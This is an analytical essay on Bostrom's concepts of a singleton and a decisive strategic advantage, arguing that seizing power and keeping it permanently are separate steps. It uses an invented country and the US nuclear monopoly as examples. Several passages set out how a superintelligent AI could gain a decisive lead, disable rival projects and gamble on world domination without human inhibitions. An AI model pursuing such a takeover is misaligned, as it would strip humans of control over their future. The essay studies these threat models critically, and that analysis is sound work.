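# Singletons and Decisive Strategic Advantage: When Taking Power Is Assumed to Be Permanent

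## Gaining an edge, taking control and keeping it

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A decisive strategic advantage, or DSA, is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve complete world domination. Both terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and are now common in discussions of what advanced AI could do to the balance of power among states, companies and AI systems. A DSA might bring about a singleton, and many writers combine the two into one story in which somebody pulls ahead, takes over and rules permanently. They usually give an argument for the takeover but often assume without argument that it would be permanent.

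In these scenarios, the actor who takes power is usually whoever first builds very capable AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI designs better AI, which in turn designs better AI, until machines far exceed human ability.

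The statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965. Its speed affects how much power one project could gain. If it takes hours or weeks, the first project to enter it could gain decades' worth of technology before anyone else reacts. If it takes months or years, several projects may be going through it at once, with none far ahead. The first essay in a blog series on the subject, *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, argues that today's language models point to a slower explosion, and that a DSA is therefore less likely.

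### Four stages, four dates

An invented country, Arden, illustrates how gaining an edge, taking control and keeping it are separate steps. In year 0 Arden's government gains a large lead in AI when its systems can do in a week the military research and planning that take its rivals a year. In year 1 it uses this lead to blind the rivals' radar and command networks, and their governments give in. Over the next four years Arden disarms foreign armies, shuts down other countries' AI programmes and replaces officials who refuse its orders. By year 5 nobody openly opposes it. In year 12 its own security service splits into two factions, both with armed units and access to Arden's AI.

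| Stage | Meaning | Date in Arden | How it could fail on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | A lead over rivals; a DSA if it is large enough for world domination | Year 0 | Arden never uses the lead, and the rivals catch up |
| Seizure | The act of taking control from those who held it | Year 1 | A rival's missile submarines survive the first blow, and Arden backs down |
| Consolidation | The period in which whoever seized power removes or absorbs the remaining rivals and makes others obey | Years 1 to 5 | Governments surrender, but their armies and provinces go on fighting |
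| Entrenchment | The state in which nobody can realistically contest or reverse the new order | Unclear | The split in year 12 brings the government down |

Observers could watch the seizure happen and the rival armies disarm, but entrenchment has no clear date because, unlike the other three, it concerns what can no longer happen. A visitor to Arden in year 6 would find quiet streets and obedient ministries, and might conclude that the order was already beyond challenge. Even the split in year 12 does not settle whether the visitor was right. If the loyal faction was always going to win in an afternoon, the order may have been entrenched all along. If the result depended on which side a few commanders took, the order was not entrenched, and the visitor was wrong to infer from the lack of opposition that opposition was impossible.

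Arden's lead in year 0 was also only a lead over other governments. The officers who quarrel in year 12 are inside the regime and have the same AI that beat the foreign armies. So a lead over rivals, however large, is not enough to predict how the leader's own people will behave. Someone who thinks that lasting rule does follow can reasonably reply that AI capable of defeating every army on Earth might also be able to replace the security service, or watch it so closely that no faction could form. But this is an additional premise about what AI can do inside a regime, and it needs its own support.

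Entrenchment is also different from permanence. Permanent means lasting with no expected end, not just for decades or centuries. Suppose that Arden survives year 12, automates its security service and becomes impossible to overthrow. Its rulers could still choose to dissolve it, or a plague could kill its officials. If it broke up in year 400 for a reason like these, it would have been entrenched for most of its existence but never permanent.

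At least one such advantage may have lapsed without its holder seizing power. According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, only the United States had both practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s. Both sides knew this would not last. Several American hawks, including senior officers, wanted a preventive war, but the proposal never got past a strategy exercise, and President Eisenhower recoiled at the number of people it would kill.

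Participants in an online reading group on Bostrom's book disagreed about whether that lead was ever decisive, in the discussion under Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*. One thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would probably have pushed it to overrun the rest of Europe. They were arguing about whether the United States could have seized power, so they did not have to answer how it would have kept control of Eurasia in 1960 or whether American voters would have kept paying for it.

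The same discussion took up the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men under Cortés and Pizarro defeated states with millions of people. Other participants pointed out that the Spaniards were helped by epidemics, hostages from the ruling group, and large numbers of local rebels. One participant noted that the rebels wrongly expected to stay well placed afterwards. In the table's terms, they were partners in the seizure but subjects by the end of the consolidation. This is one more reason to date the two stages separately, since the group that takes power can differ from the group that holds it.

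### Where the two concepts come from

Hans Morgenthau, a theorist of international politics, identified the abilities to take control of the world and to keep it long before the literature on AI did. In *Politics Among Nations* (fourth edition, 1967), he argued that modern weapons, transport and communications make it technically possible to conquer the world and "to keep the world in that conquered state". The great ancient empires lacked this technology, so despite their size they could neither complete the conquest of their world nor make it last.

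Morgenthau therefore uses separate verbs for conquering and keeping, though he attributes both to technology, which he says lets a ruler extend control "to every corner of the globe regardless of geography and season". Technology helps a great deal with distance and bad weather, but less with a quarrel among the people who operate it, which is how Arden gets into trouble.

The word "singleton" entered the discussion through a mailing list. In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate on the "singularity", the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's name for a point after which self-improving superintelligences would overturn everything familiar. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that he invited 34 people, including Bostrom, to comment, that thirteen did, and that a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians email list.

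On the third day of that discussion, Bostrom replied to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became an early advocate of AI safety. His reply, *Re: List of Zone Barriers* (Bostrom, 1998), defined a singleton as "a power which does not face any external competition", constrained only by physical nature and its own standards. He then made a separate claim, which he called the singleton thesis, that "a permanent singleton will form in the non-distant future".

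If a singleton were permanent by definition, the adjective in the thesis would have been redundant. The natural reading is that a singleton could in principle be temporary, and that Bostrom was predicting one that would last. One adjective in a quick mailing-list post is weak evidence, but the post does define a singleton in one sentence and predict how long the expected one will last in another. Bostrom was also correcting Yudkowsky, who had taken the idea to imply a world without competition. Bostrom replied that a singleton could run a "tooth-and-claw ecology" internally if it wanted to. He meant competition among the inhabitants, not revolt against those at the top, but the early definition concerned only outside rivals and left open what could happen inside.

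In November, Bostrom (1998) wrote in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming* that he was "still looking for a really good definition" of a singleton. He explained that the concept did not require a single mind and had more to do with global efficiency. His example was Hanson's model of a Darwinian race to colonise space. Such a race uses up resources that a coordinated civilisation would save, so a singleton would rule it out.

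A week later another member of the list suggested "noncoercive world government" as a name for the idea. Bostrom (1998) replied by imagining a population of uploads, minds that run on computers, and a singleton that arranges their world so that nobody can physically harm or rob anyone else. Arden keeps order through officers who may change their minds, but this singleton builds order into the world its subjects live in, so it is much harder to see where a split would start.

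Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, described futures in which evolutionary competition gradually eliminates everything that people value, for instance because unconscious but efficient minds crowd out conscious ones. He argued that if evolution tends that way by default, civilisation can escape only by taking control of its own evolution, and that this requires a singleton, a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the top. His definition doesn't specify how long a singleton must last, but his argument requires a long-lived one, since a singleton that fell apart after a century would only have postponed the competition. This may be part of why the word so easily came to imply permanence.

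The standard statement came a year later in Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which he presents as a write-up of informal remarks from 2002, although the mailing-list posts are four years older than that. The definition now includes the ability to prevent both internal and external threats to the singleton's supremacy. The note also describes the precursor of the DSA, in which an agency obtains "a decisive lead" through a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and uses it to stop others from catching up. Bostrom calls a singleton a "plausible outcome" of many such cases. At the end he makes a separate claim about permanence, that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies develop far enough to prevent challenges from within.

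The fixed phrase "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA) dates from 2014, when Bostrom used it as the title of the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*. In his account, the first superintelligence might obtain a DSA and would then be in a position to form a singleton. That doesn't mean it would form one, or that the singleton would last forever.

Readers soon began to treat taking control and keeping it as one step. Within weeks of the book's American publication, one participant in Grace's reading group explained that a singleton is an entity "that has attained and keeps ultimate power in society". *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, written a decade later, glosses Bostrom's singleton as "a permanent world government". It also describes Yudkowsky's "pivotal act", in which somebody uses an aligned AI, one that does what its makers intend, to halt every competing project and thereby lock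 in a good future. This description treats the result of a single act as lasting indefinitely.

The assumption now has an audience well beyond philosophy. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay that circulated widely in the technology industry and in Washington, predicts a race between the United States and China, each convinced that exclusive control of AGI would give it unprecedented influence over the future. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 describes a race to achieve "global dominance" in AI. Neither phrase specifies how long the advantage would last, so either could mean a lead of some years or permanent control. A government in Arden's position in year 0 would want to know which of these it was about to gain, and so would its rivals. When does taking power imply keeping it, and who has assumed that it does?

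## What the definition of a singleton says about permanence

The 2005 note *What is a Singleton?* contains a line that could be cited to support the view that a singleton lasts forever by definition. Bostrom writes that the agency at the top could prevent "any threats (internal or external)" to its survival and dominance, and could control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. An agency that can prevent any threat to its existence would seem able to exist for as long as it likes.

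Yet the same note ends with the more cautious claim that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", given the right security technologies. If the ability to prevent any threat already covered every future threat, "might" would be an odd word and the condition about technology would be unnecessary. Either Bostrom contradicted himself within a few pages, or "any threats" covers less than it seems to.

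### Three readings of "any threats"

A threat exists at some times and not at others, and Bostrom doesn't specify which times he means. There are at least three possibilities:

- On the present reading, a singleton can defeat every threat that exists now.
- On the foreseeable reading, it can also head off every threat that a well-informed observer could now predict.
- On the all-future reading, it can prevent every threat that will ever arise, including those that nobody has thought of.

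On the present reading, a world order that is a singleton on 1 January may no longer be one on 2 January, because a new threat could appear overnight. On the foreseeable reading, it should remain a singleton until something surprising happens. Only the all-future reading makes permanence part of the definition, because a world order that meets it on 1 January can already prevent the threats of every later date.

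Even if the definition is read as covering all future time, Bostrom is describing an ability. A government can have the means to put down a mutiny and fail to use them, or it can decide to dissolve itself. So on this reading, a singleton *can* last forever if it wants to and stays alert.

The choice of reading also affects when an actor becomes a singleton. On the present reading, the invented country Arden became a singleton in about year 5, when open opposition ended. On the all-future reading, it became one only when its rule was entrenched, if that ever happened, and nobody could observe that date. So a writer who uses the all-future reading and says that Arden was a singleton from year 5 has assumed, without argument, that its rule was entrenched by then.

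Bostrom's other writings count against the all-future reading. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, he imagines that the winners of a general war form a stable alliance, which he calls a kind of singleton. To be "assured of stability", the alliance would have to lack external competitors and also regulate its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution could arise.

A footnote in the same paper considers how a singleton that colonises space could hold together for millions of years. Bostrom suggests giving all colonisers a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, and checking their offspring more strictly as technology improves, so that the probability of defection approaches zero. He adds that a singleton could postpone colonisation until it had the technology "necessary to ensure its own long-term stability". This implies that a singleton can exist before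 its long-term stability is assured.

The clearest case is in a footnote to a later paper. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists reasons why a singleton might choose not to develop some technology, and one is that it "is not certain it will remain stable". A world government in this position might avoid inventions that would help rebels, or weapons that could cause havoc if it dissolved. On the all-future reading, a singleton cannot dissolve against its will, but this government might still worry about dissolving because it might not know that it was a singleton.

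Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses the term in a similar way. According to the reading group notes in *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom asks what capabilities a "wise singleton" would need to take over much of the accessible universe. "Singleton" here means being internally coordinated and having no opponents, and "wise" means being patient and savvy about existential risks. If a singleton were sure to survive by definition, it would have less need to be savvy about those risks.

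Choosing between the other two readings is harder. The 2012 paper describes a superintelligent singleton as an agent that "faces no significant intelligent rivals or opposition", which sounds like a description of the present. But the 2005 note uses the verb "prevent", and people usually prevent things that haven't happened yet, so the foreseeable reading seems to fit the note best.

### Four orders that end, or might

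The three readings differ on orders that don't last. The table assumes that each order could defeat every opponent it faced until shortly before it ended.

| Order | Present reading | Foreseeable reading | All-future reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A democratic world republic whose regions break away after 50 years | A singleton until the breakaway | A singleton until then, if nobody could have predicted the breakaway | Never a singleton |
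| A world order resting on shared values that slowly diverge | A singleton until some unclear date | Doubtful from the start, since values often change | Never a singleton |
| A world dictatorship that collapses when its ruler dies | A singleton while the ruler lives | Not a singleton, unless the ruler had a credible plan for the succession | Never a singleton |
| Arden, if the split in year 12 brings it down | A singleton from about year 5 to year 12 | Depends on whether Arden could have foreseen and stopped the split | Never a singleton |

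The republic is a harder case if it ends by a vote. Bostrom lists a democratic world republic as an example of a singleton and writes that a singleton's inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals. Suppose that in year 50 the citizens vote to replace the republic with 200 independent states. If the citizens are the agency at the top, they ended the republic by their own choice, and it could have been a singleton even on the all-future reading. If the agency is the central government, and it wanted to continue, then the vote was an internal threat that it failed to prevent. To prevent it, the government would have to be able to overrule its voters on whether it should exist, and many people would then no longer call the republic democratic.

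The second case comes from Bostrom's suggestion that a singleton could form without any central office, if all advanced individuals or cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values. The agency would then consist of these values and everyone who holds them. If half of humanity later adopts different values, the singleton has ended, though probably not on any particular day. If everyone's values instead change together over 300 years, a single agency exists throughout and nobody challenges it, but by the end it pursues different goals.

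Whether a singleton has survived depends on what makes it the same agency over time. Bostrom's 2012 paper suggests that for software agents that can copy and modify themselves, keeping the same goals might be a key aspect of survival. By that standard, if a singleton's goals change, a second singleton has replaced the first, even though the world has never been without one. A claim that a singleton would be permanent could therefore mean that the world will always have a single top authority, or, more strongly, that the same goals will always guide it. According to Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution*, for a population to preserve its values forever, its members would have to live indefinitely without changing their preferences, or reproduce almost exclusively in ways that pass those preferences on undiluted.

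A world dictatorship, which Bostrom gives as an example of a singleton, can satisfy the present reading without satisfying the foreseeable one. While the ruler is alive and unchallenged, no current threat can topple the regime, but everybody knows that the ruler will die. Bostrom doesn't mention succession. One could reply that the agency is the office rather than the person, so an orderly succession would leave the singleton intact. That seems right, but then its survival depends on what the generals and ministers do when the ruler dies.

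In Arden, the security service already had weapons and access to the government's AI before it split, so an adviser in year 5 could have warned of the danger. If Arden could have disarmed or replaced the service then, it was a singleton on the foreseeable reading, and it fell because it didn't use its powers. If it couldn't have, it was not a singleton on that reading, even if year 6 was peaceful.

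On the all-future reading, nobody could tell whether Arden was a singleton even if the loyal faction won, because a worse split might come in year 40. People could confirm that an order was a singleton only after it had outlasted every threat. The word "singleton" would be of little use for describing a government while it was in power, which is a practical reason to avoid this reading.

### Threats that no agency could prevent

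*Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (Technically Exists, 2018) questions whether any agency could have the power that Bostrom describes. The post defines an inevitable threat as one that eliminates an agency whatever it does, though the agency may be able to delay it for a finite time. A universal inevitable threat would do this to every possible agency. If even one such threat exists, no agency, including a singleton, can prevent all threats to itself.

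The post lists several ways all agencies might end. The universe might reach heat death, a state of maximum entropy in which nothing can process information. It might expand so fast that it tears all matter apart, or collapse into a single point. Some resource that every agency needs might run out earlier. Space might also be unstable, and a bubble of lower-energy vacuum could then form and spread at the speed of light, destroying every agency in its path.

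The argument is valid, and the blogger is probably right that at least one of these threats is real. But taken literally, the argument also makes a singleton impossible on the foreseeable reading, because physicists can foresee heat death. If space is unstable, that danger exists today, so a singleton would be impossible on the present reading too. Bostrom more likely meant something narrower by "threats".

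One of Bostrom's examples supports this. He writes that a superintelligent machine would be a singleton if it were so powerful that "no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans". The threats in this example come from other agents. The blogger's definition excludes such threats, because an agent that can cause a threat can also refrain from causing it, and the threat therefore isn't inevitable for that agent. So if "threats" means threats from opponents, the objection doesn't apply.

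However, this defence weakens the link between the definition and permanence. If only opponents count as threats, an asteroid or a plague could destroy a singleton that was able to prevent every threat. On the all-future reading, a singleton would then be impossible to overthrow but not necessarily permanent. Alternatively, one could count natural dangers as threats, except those that no possible agency could prevent. A human world government would then have to survive everything that the most capable possible superintelligence could survive, so almost none of Bostrom's own examples would qualify.

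Decay is a harder case than the end of the universe because it needs no opponent and may not be inevitable. In his Overcoming Bias post *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson observes that large software systems and legal codes become more tangled with age, until they are very hard to change. Older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall, but biospheres and competitive industries keep renewing themselves. Hanson asks which group global governance belongs to and doesn't claim to know.

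These analogies are weak evidence about a world government that runs on advanced technology, but they show a gap in the definition. A world government could have every opponent under control and still become unable to reform its own rules, feed its population or pay its soldiers. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson mentions a further worry, that a world government might "commit civilizational suicide". Bostrom's note doesn't settle whether these count as "internal threats".

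### What the concept was for

Bostrom introduced the concept to group together very different world orders that share one essential property, "the ability to solve global coordination problems". In these problems, separate parties acting for their own reasons bring about a result that is bad for all or most of them. Bostrom lists four that may be especially important for humanity's future, and a singleton would have to last longer to solve some of them than others.

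- **Arms races.** A singleton could stop an arms race for as long as it existed. If it dissolved after 50 years, its successors would still know how to build the weapons, and the race could resume.
- **A race to colonise space.** To prevent a wasteful scramble, a singleton would probably have to last until it had settled who owned what, and until distant colonists had good reason to respect the settlement.
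- **Extreme inequality.** One state or small group might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or to take most of the world's resources. A singleton that formed beforehand could share the benefits more equally. This might take only decades, if the recipients could keep their shares afterwards.
- **Harmful evolution.** A singleton would have to hold back evolutionary competition for as long as the pressure existed, which could be indefinitely.

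The purpose of the singleton concept doesn't generally require permanence. A world government that lasted 30 years and prevented a nuclear war would have solved a coordination problem, and the effects could far outlast the government. Harmful evolution is the only problem that clearly requires a permanent singleton.

In the same note, Bostrom explains why a bad singleton might last longer than a bad state. If a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, its neighbours may overtake or invade it, some of its people may emigrate, and foreign science and technology may filter in. More successful societies can also inspire reform or revolution. None of this would happen under a bad singleton, because nothing would exist outside it. He adds that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies within itself to reduce this risk.

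This is a good reason to expect a bad singleton to last longer than a bad state, but not to expect it to be permanent. The missing correctives are all external, so a world government's own officials could still quarrel, conspire or refuse orders. Ruling this out would take something more, such as the security technologies in the note's last paragraph. A lack of competitors could also make a government worse at governing. Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias that, without external competition, politics can turn more freely to internal conflict and rent seeking, the pursuit of income without producing anything in return. He also thinks governments would find it easier to suppress dissent and entrench themselves. A world government might therefore be harder to remove but more likely to fail on its own.

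### How later summaries changed the wording

Bostrom later used a shorter definition that doesn't mention threats. In *Superintelligence*, as quoted in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), a singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. Permanence comes up elsewhere in the book, where Bostrom writes that a project far enough ahead would have the opportunity to turn its lead "into permanent control" by disabling its competitors.

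Other people's summaries of Bostrom's definition are sometimes stronger than the original and sometimes weaker. A popular online encyclopaedia describes a singleton as capable of "permanently preventing" internal and external threats to its supremacy. Bostrom's definition doesn't include "permanently", and adding it makes the all-future reading part of the definition. The entry also warns that the consequences of a bad singleton "can never be undone". This follows if singletons are permanent by definition, but on Bostrom's wording it needs an argument about security technology.

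LessWrong's *Singleton*, a wiki entry on an online forum about rationality and AI, leaves both "any" and "permanently" out of its definition. However, it says a singleton "would provide strong stability", while Bostrom wrote only that one "might" be stable. The EA Forum (2021), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has the weakest definition. It requires only that humanity behave "roughly like a coherent agent", so a world that did this for ten years would qualify.

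Some writers use "singleton" in a way that leaves open whether it is permanent. The LessWrong post *Singleton: the risks and benefits of one world governments* treats a singleton as a world government and warns separately about a "stable" tyrannical one. The adjective would be unnecessary if all singletons were stable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses under separate headings how a group could concentrate power and how it could lock in its values.

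Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, an article in a US military journal, comes closer to requiring a singleton to last. Zweibelson writes that no empire or nation-state has been a singleton, because each had "an expiration date" and none extended to all of civilisation. The second reason is enough by itself, since an empire with independent neighbours is not a singleton, however long it lasts. The first reason excludes empires only if a singleton has to last.

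*Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) narrows the concept of a singleton to a centralised AI that makes all the world's decisions, then objects that rigid control from the top nearly always creates pressure to challenge it. This is a reasonable doubt about whether such an AI would remain in power. It applies less to Bostrom's broader concept, which allows a singleton to contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does.

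The most confusing change is in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019), which attributes to Bostrom a definition of a singleton as a single AGI with a decisive strategic advantage over humans and other AIs. This definition treats a singleton, which is a type of world order, as the same thing as a lead that might produce one. An AI that had such an advantage but never used it would then be a singleton, even if the world's governments still made their own decisions.

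## What a decisive strategic advantage does and does not include

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) as a level of advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The definition concerns what a project could do at a given time, compared with everyone else. It doesn't specify whether the project ever uses that ability or how long the ability lasts. Arden gained its lead in year 0 and used it in year 1. If its government had never acted and its rivals had caught up in year 3, Arden would still have had a DSA in the meantime.

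Whether an actor has a DSA also depends on its rivals. According to the EA Forum wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. So an actor can lose a DSA without getting weaker, if its rivals grow stronger.

Bostrom doesn't specify how long the domination must last. An actor that could conquer every country but would lose them all within ten years seems to satisfy his wording. If the world were in constant revolt and the conquest fell apart in a week, the domination arguably wouldn't be "complete", but a ruler could have full control for ten years and then lose it.

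Permanence does come up elsewhere in the chapter. On the opening page, Bostrom asks whether any project might secure "an overwhelming and permanent lead". Near the end he discusses turning "a temporary strategic advantage into a permanent singleton". In that passage, only the world order built with the advantage is permanent.

### How a front-runner could get one

Bostrom begins Chapter 5 by asking whether the leading AI project would get a DSA. This is likely if the intelligence explosion is very fast and unlikely if it is very slow. The cases in between are harder to judge, so he looks at six technologies in which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, including the atomic bomb, satellites and intercontinental missiles. The slower country was between one and 60 months behind.

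He then gives an example in which a project takes 12 months to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before its nearest rival. A project reaches the crossover point after nine months. From then on, the AI's own work drives most of its further improvement, and progress speeds up, so reaching strong superintelligence takes only three more months.

| Milestone | Leader | Follower |
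|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | Month 0 | Month 6 |
| Crossover point | Month 9 | Month 15 |
| Strong superintelligence | Month 12 | Month 18 |

The leader finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover point. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a DSA, which it could use to disable the competing projects. If it held back, the follower would become strongly superintelligent in month 18. Whether the leader would still be decisively ahead by then depends on how fast AI improves beyond that level, which isn't given in the example.

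Followers can also catch up by copying. Bostrom thinks a leader might prevent this by sabotaging its rivals or by getting so far ahead that they could no longer understand its advances. An AI might also keep secrets better than a human organisation, because its parts need not have preferences of their own that someone could exploit with a bribe. But he notes that software could be especially easy to steal, since a thief can carry it on a memory device.

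Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was more sceptical in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's summary of the chapter. He argued that new technologies usually spread, because their inventors gain more by selling them than by keeping them to themselves, and because a small group does research more slowly than the rest of the world. By his estimate, a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else.

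A participant in the discussion replied that the team wouldn't need to outproduce the world if it could gain control of, say, the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano answered that AI looked better suited to production than to war, so a dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to steal other people's. This seems right for a firm that grows rich in full view of governments, but less so for one that gains its abilities suddenly and in secret. Christiano accepted that very fast changes could lead to a DSA.

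Grace added that AI could surpass the combined efforts of humanity without giving anyone a DSA, if different parties controlled their own copies. Each party would be powerful compared with people in the past, but none would have a decisive lead over the others.

### Why the holder might not use it

Bostrom discusses the step from a DSA to a singleton under a separate heading, focusing mostly on motives. He gives several reasons why human leaders might hold back and argues that a superintelligent AI might not share them.

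An AI might gamble on world domination when a human government would not, partly because humans value extra resources less as they get more. Most people wouldn't stake everything they own on a coin flip that might double it, and states don't usually risk all their territory for a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold expansion. Both gambles leave the expected total unchanged (0.5 × 2 = 1 and 0.1 × 10 = 1). An AI that valued every unit of resources equally would be indifferent to them, and would accept if the odds improved slightly.

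People also follow moral rules against certain acts, settle for results that are good enough, and act out social roles. They know that successful revolutions often fail to deliver what their leaders promised, which makes them wary of unprecedented actions they can't undo. Bostrom argues that an AI need not have such rules and might predict the outcome better. This is a reason to think an AI could lack these inhibitions, but how likely that is depends on how people design it.

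Conspirators also have reason to fear each other. Suppose 60 members of a group of 100 could take power and exclude the other 40. Then 35 of the 60 could exclude the remaining 25, and 20 of those 35 could exclude the other 15. Each of the original 100 may therefore prefer to keep the existing rules rather than start this process. A single unified AI wouldn't have this problem. Bostrom adds in a note that the problem might still apply to humans who control an AI, unless they find new ways to commit reliably to an agreement.

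He presents this as a reason not to seize power, but it is also a reason to doubt that the group could keep power. The 35 who remain are no safer from one another ten years after the takeover than on the first day. An AI that acted as a single agent would avoid both difficulties, which may be why it is easier to treat taking power and keeping it as the same thing in stories about AI than in stories about governments.

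The last reason is cost. Bostrom writes that world conquest through nuclear war would have been almost unthinkably costly for the United States, even when it alone had the bomb. A country with a much larger lead might be able to disarm all others easily and without hurting anyone, or persuade their populations to disarm through very effective propaganda. The nuclear monopoly and the larger lead could both be decisive by his definition, but a government would be far more tempted to use the larger lead. Bostrom concludes that a future power with superintelligence and a large enough advantage would be more likely to form a singleton than past powers were.

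### Definitions that ask for more

Some later writers use the same term for a more demanding condition. The EA Forum's wiki entry began as one sentence that closely followed Bostrom (EA Forum, 2020). In 2023 an editor added that a DSA is relative to the agent's situation. A later edit added that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, "perhaps requiring unassailability by existing or future attacks".

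The addition applies to the domination rather than the advantage, so on this version a DSA can still lapse before anyone uses it. A government might be able to build an unassailable world order in March but not in April. If it did build one, no later attack could bring it down. The order would be nearly permanent, although it could still decay or its rulers could dissolve it. The word "perhaps" also makes unassailability a suggestion rather than a requirement.

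Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, an English translation of a 2018 Japanese paper, quotes Bostrom's definition and then makes it "more specific" by saying that an agent has a DSA if it has effective countermeasures against all possible moves by its opponents. Takahashi adds that the resulting hegemony is difficult to overturn.

If "all possible moves" includes moves that opponents could make many years later, nothing they do can end the advantage. Takahashi accepts that this is a high bar, since an agent would have to predict its whole environment as well as its rivals, and would need orders of magnitude more computing power than any of them. He also assumes that imbalances of power normally even out after a while. A temporary lead could still become decisive if its holder turned it into a stronger one before the others caught up, so he too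 distinguishes temporary leads from permanent ones.

Bostrom distinguishes having a DSA from being willing to use it, but *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* includes both in the definition, on the grounds that an option nobody would ever choose hardly counts as an advantage. Under this definition, an actor has a DSA if it has the unilateral ability and the "plausible political will" to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own, while it continues to develop. A terrorist group might be willing to use a bioweapon that killed 99% of humanity, while a democratic country would not, so the same weapon might give the group a DSA but not the country.

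The essay justifies the new test by arguing that an actor who could *permanently* halt its rivals' progress would eventually dominate the world, since it would keep improving while they stood still. The final wording leaves out "permanently", so an actor might pass the test by blocking its rivals for five years. The argument for eventual domination doesn't cover that case, because the rivals could then resume their research.

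The most demanding version comes from *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written by Mateusz at the research group Convergence Analysis. In this account, advocates of an AI race seem to want the United States to be able to impose its values on other countries at an acceptable moral cost and ensure that those values prevail in the long run. Mateusz doubts that even a large lead would make this possible. The United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to get the governments it wanted.

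A more extreme example is North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, where a few dozen to a few hundred people with stone-age technology have violently rejected attempts at contact. Industrialised countries could easily destroy the islanders, but Mateusz argues that they could not impose their will on them at an acceptable moral cost. He admits that outsiders have little to gain there, so the case is weak evidence about what a determined conqueror could do. It does show how much stricter the requirement becomes when it includes "acceptable moral cost".

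| Definition | What the holder must be able to do | Must it be willing? | Does the definition include permanence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Achieve complete world domination | No | No |
| EA Forum, current entry | Achieve a domination that perhaps no existing or future attack could end | No | Nearly, for the domination but not for the advantage |
| Takahashi | Counter every possible move by its opponents | No | Nearly, if future moves count |
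| *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* | Stop others from developing stronger technology while continuing its own development | Yes | No, but the argument for it does |
| Mateusz, most ambitious version | Impose its values at an acceptable moral cost and make them prevail in the long run | The cost must be one it can accept | Nearly, since its values must prevail in the long run |

### The American nuclear monopoly

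Bostrom's main historical example is the American nuclear monopoly, which began with the first atomic test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Bostrom writes that during this period, and for some time afterwards, the United States may have held a decisive military advantage or been "in a position to achieve" one. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine article based on the chapter, is less careful and says the United States "had the opportunity" to create a singleton.

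For most of this period, the monopoly rested on a small number of bombs. The Department of Energy (1993) gives these figures for the American stockpile:

| Year | Bombs built | Bombs in the stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 |
| 1946 | 7 | 9 |
| 1947 | 4 | 13 |
| 1948 | 43 | 50 |
| 1949 | 123 | 170 |
| 1950 | 264 | 299 |

Even these figures may be too high for the early years. In early 1947, the stockpile probably consisted of parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled. The United States then built more than twice as many bombs in 1949 as in the previous four years together. Its lead in the number of bombs was almost certainly larger in 1950, after it had lost its monopoly, than in 1946.

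In the 1940s the US government kept the size of its nuclear stockpile secret, so an American threat could have seemed more frightening than the arsenal behind it, unless Soviet spies had learned how small it was. The Energy Secretary released official figures for 1946 to 1961 in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013), about a decade after historians had published numbers for the earliest years.

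Bostrom describes two ways in which the United States might have used its nuclear monopoly to create a singleton. The violent one was to build as many bombs as possible, threaten a first strike on the industry of any country that tried to develop its own, and carry out the threat if necessary. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both advocated something like this. Russell seems to have wanted the threat mainly as a way to make the Soviet Union accept international control. Von Neumann reportedly asked why, if the Soviet Union was to be bombed tomorrow, it should not be bombed today. Bostrom notes that the remark may have been partly a pose to impress anti-communist officials.

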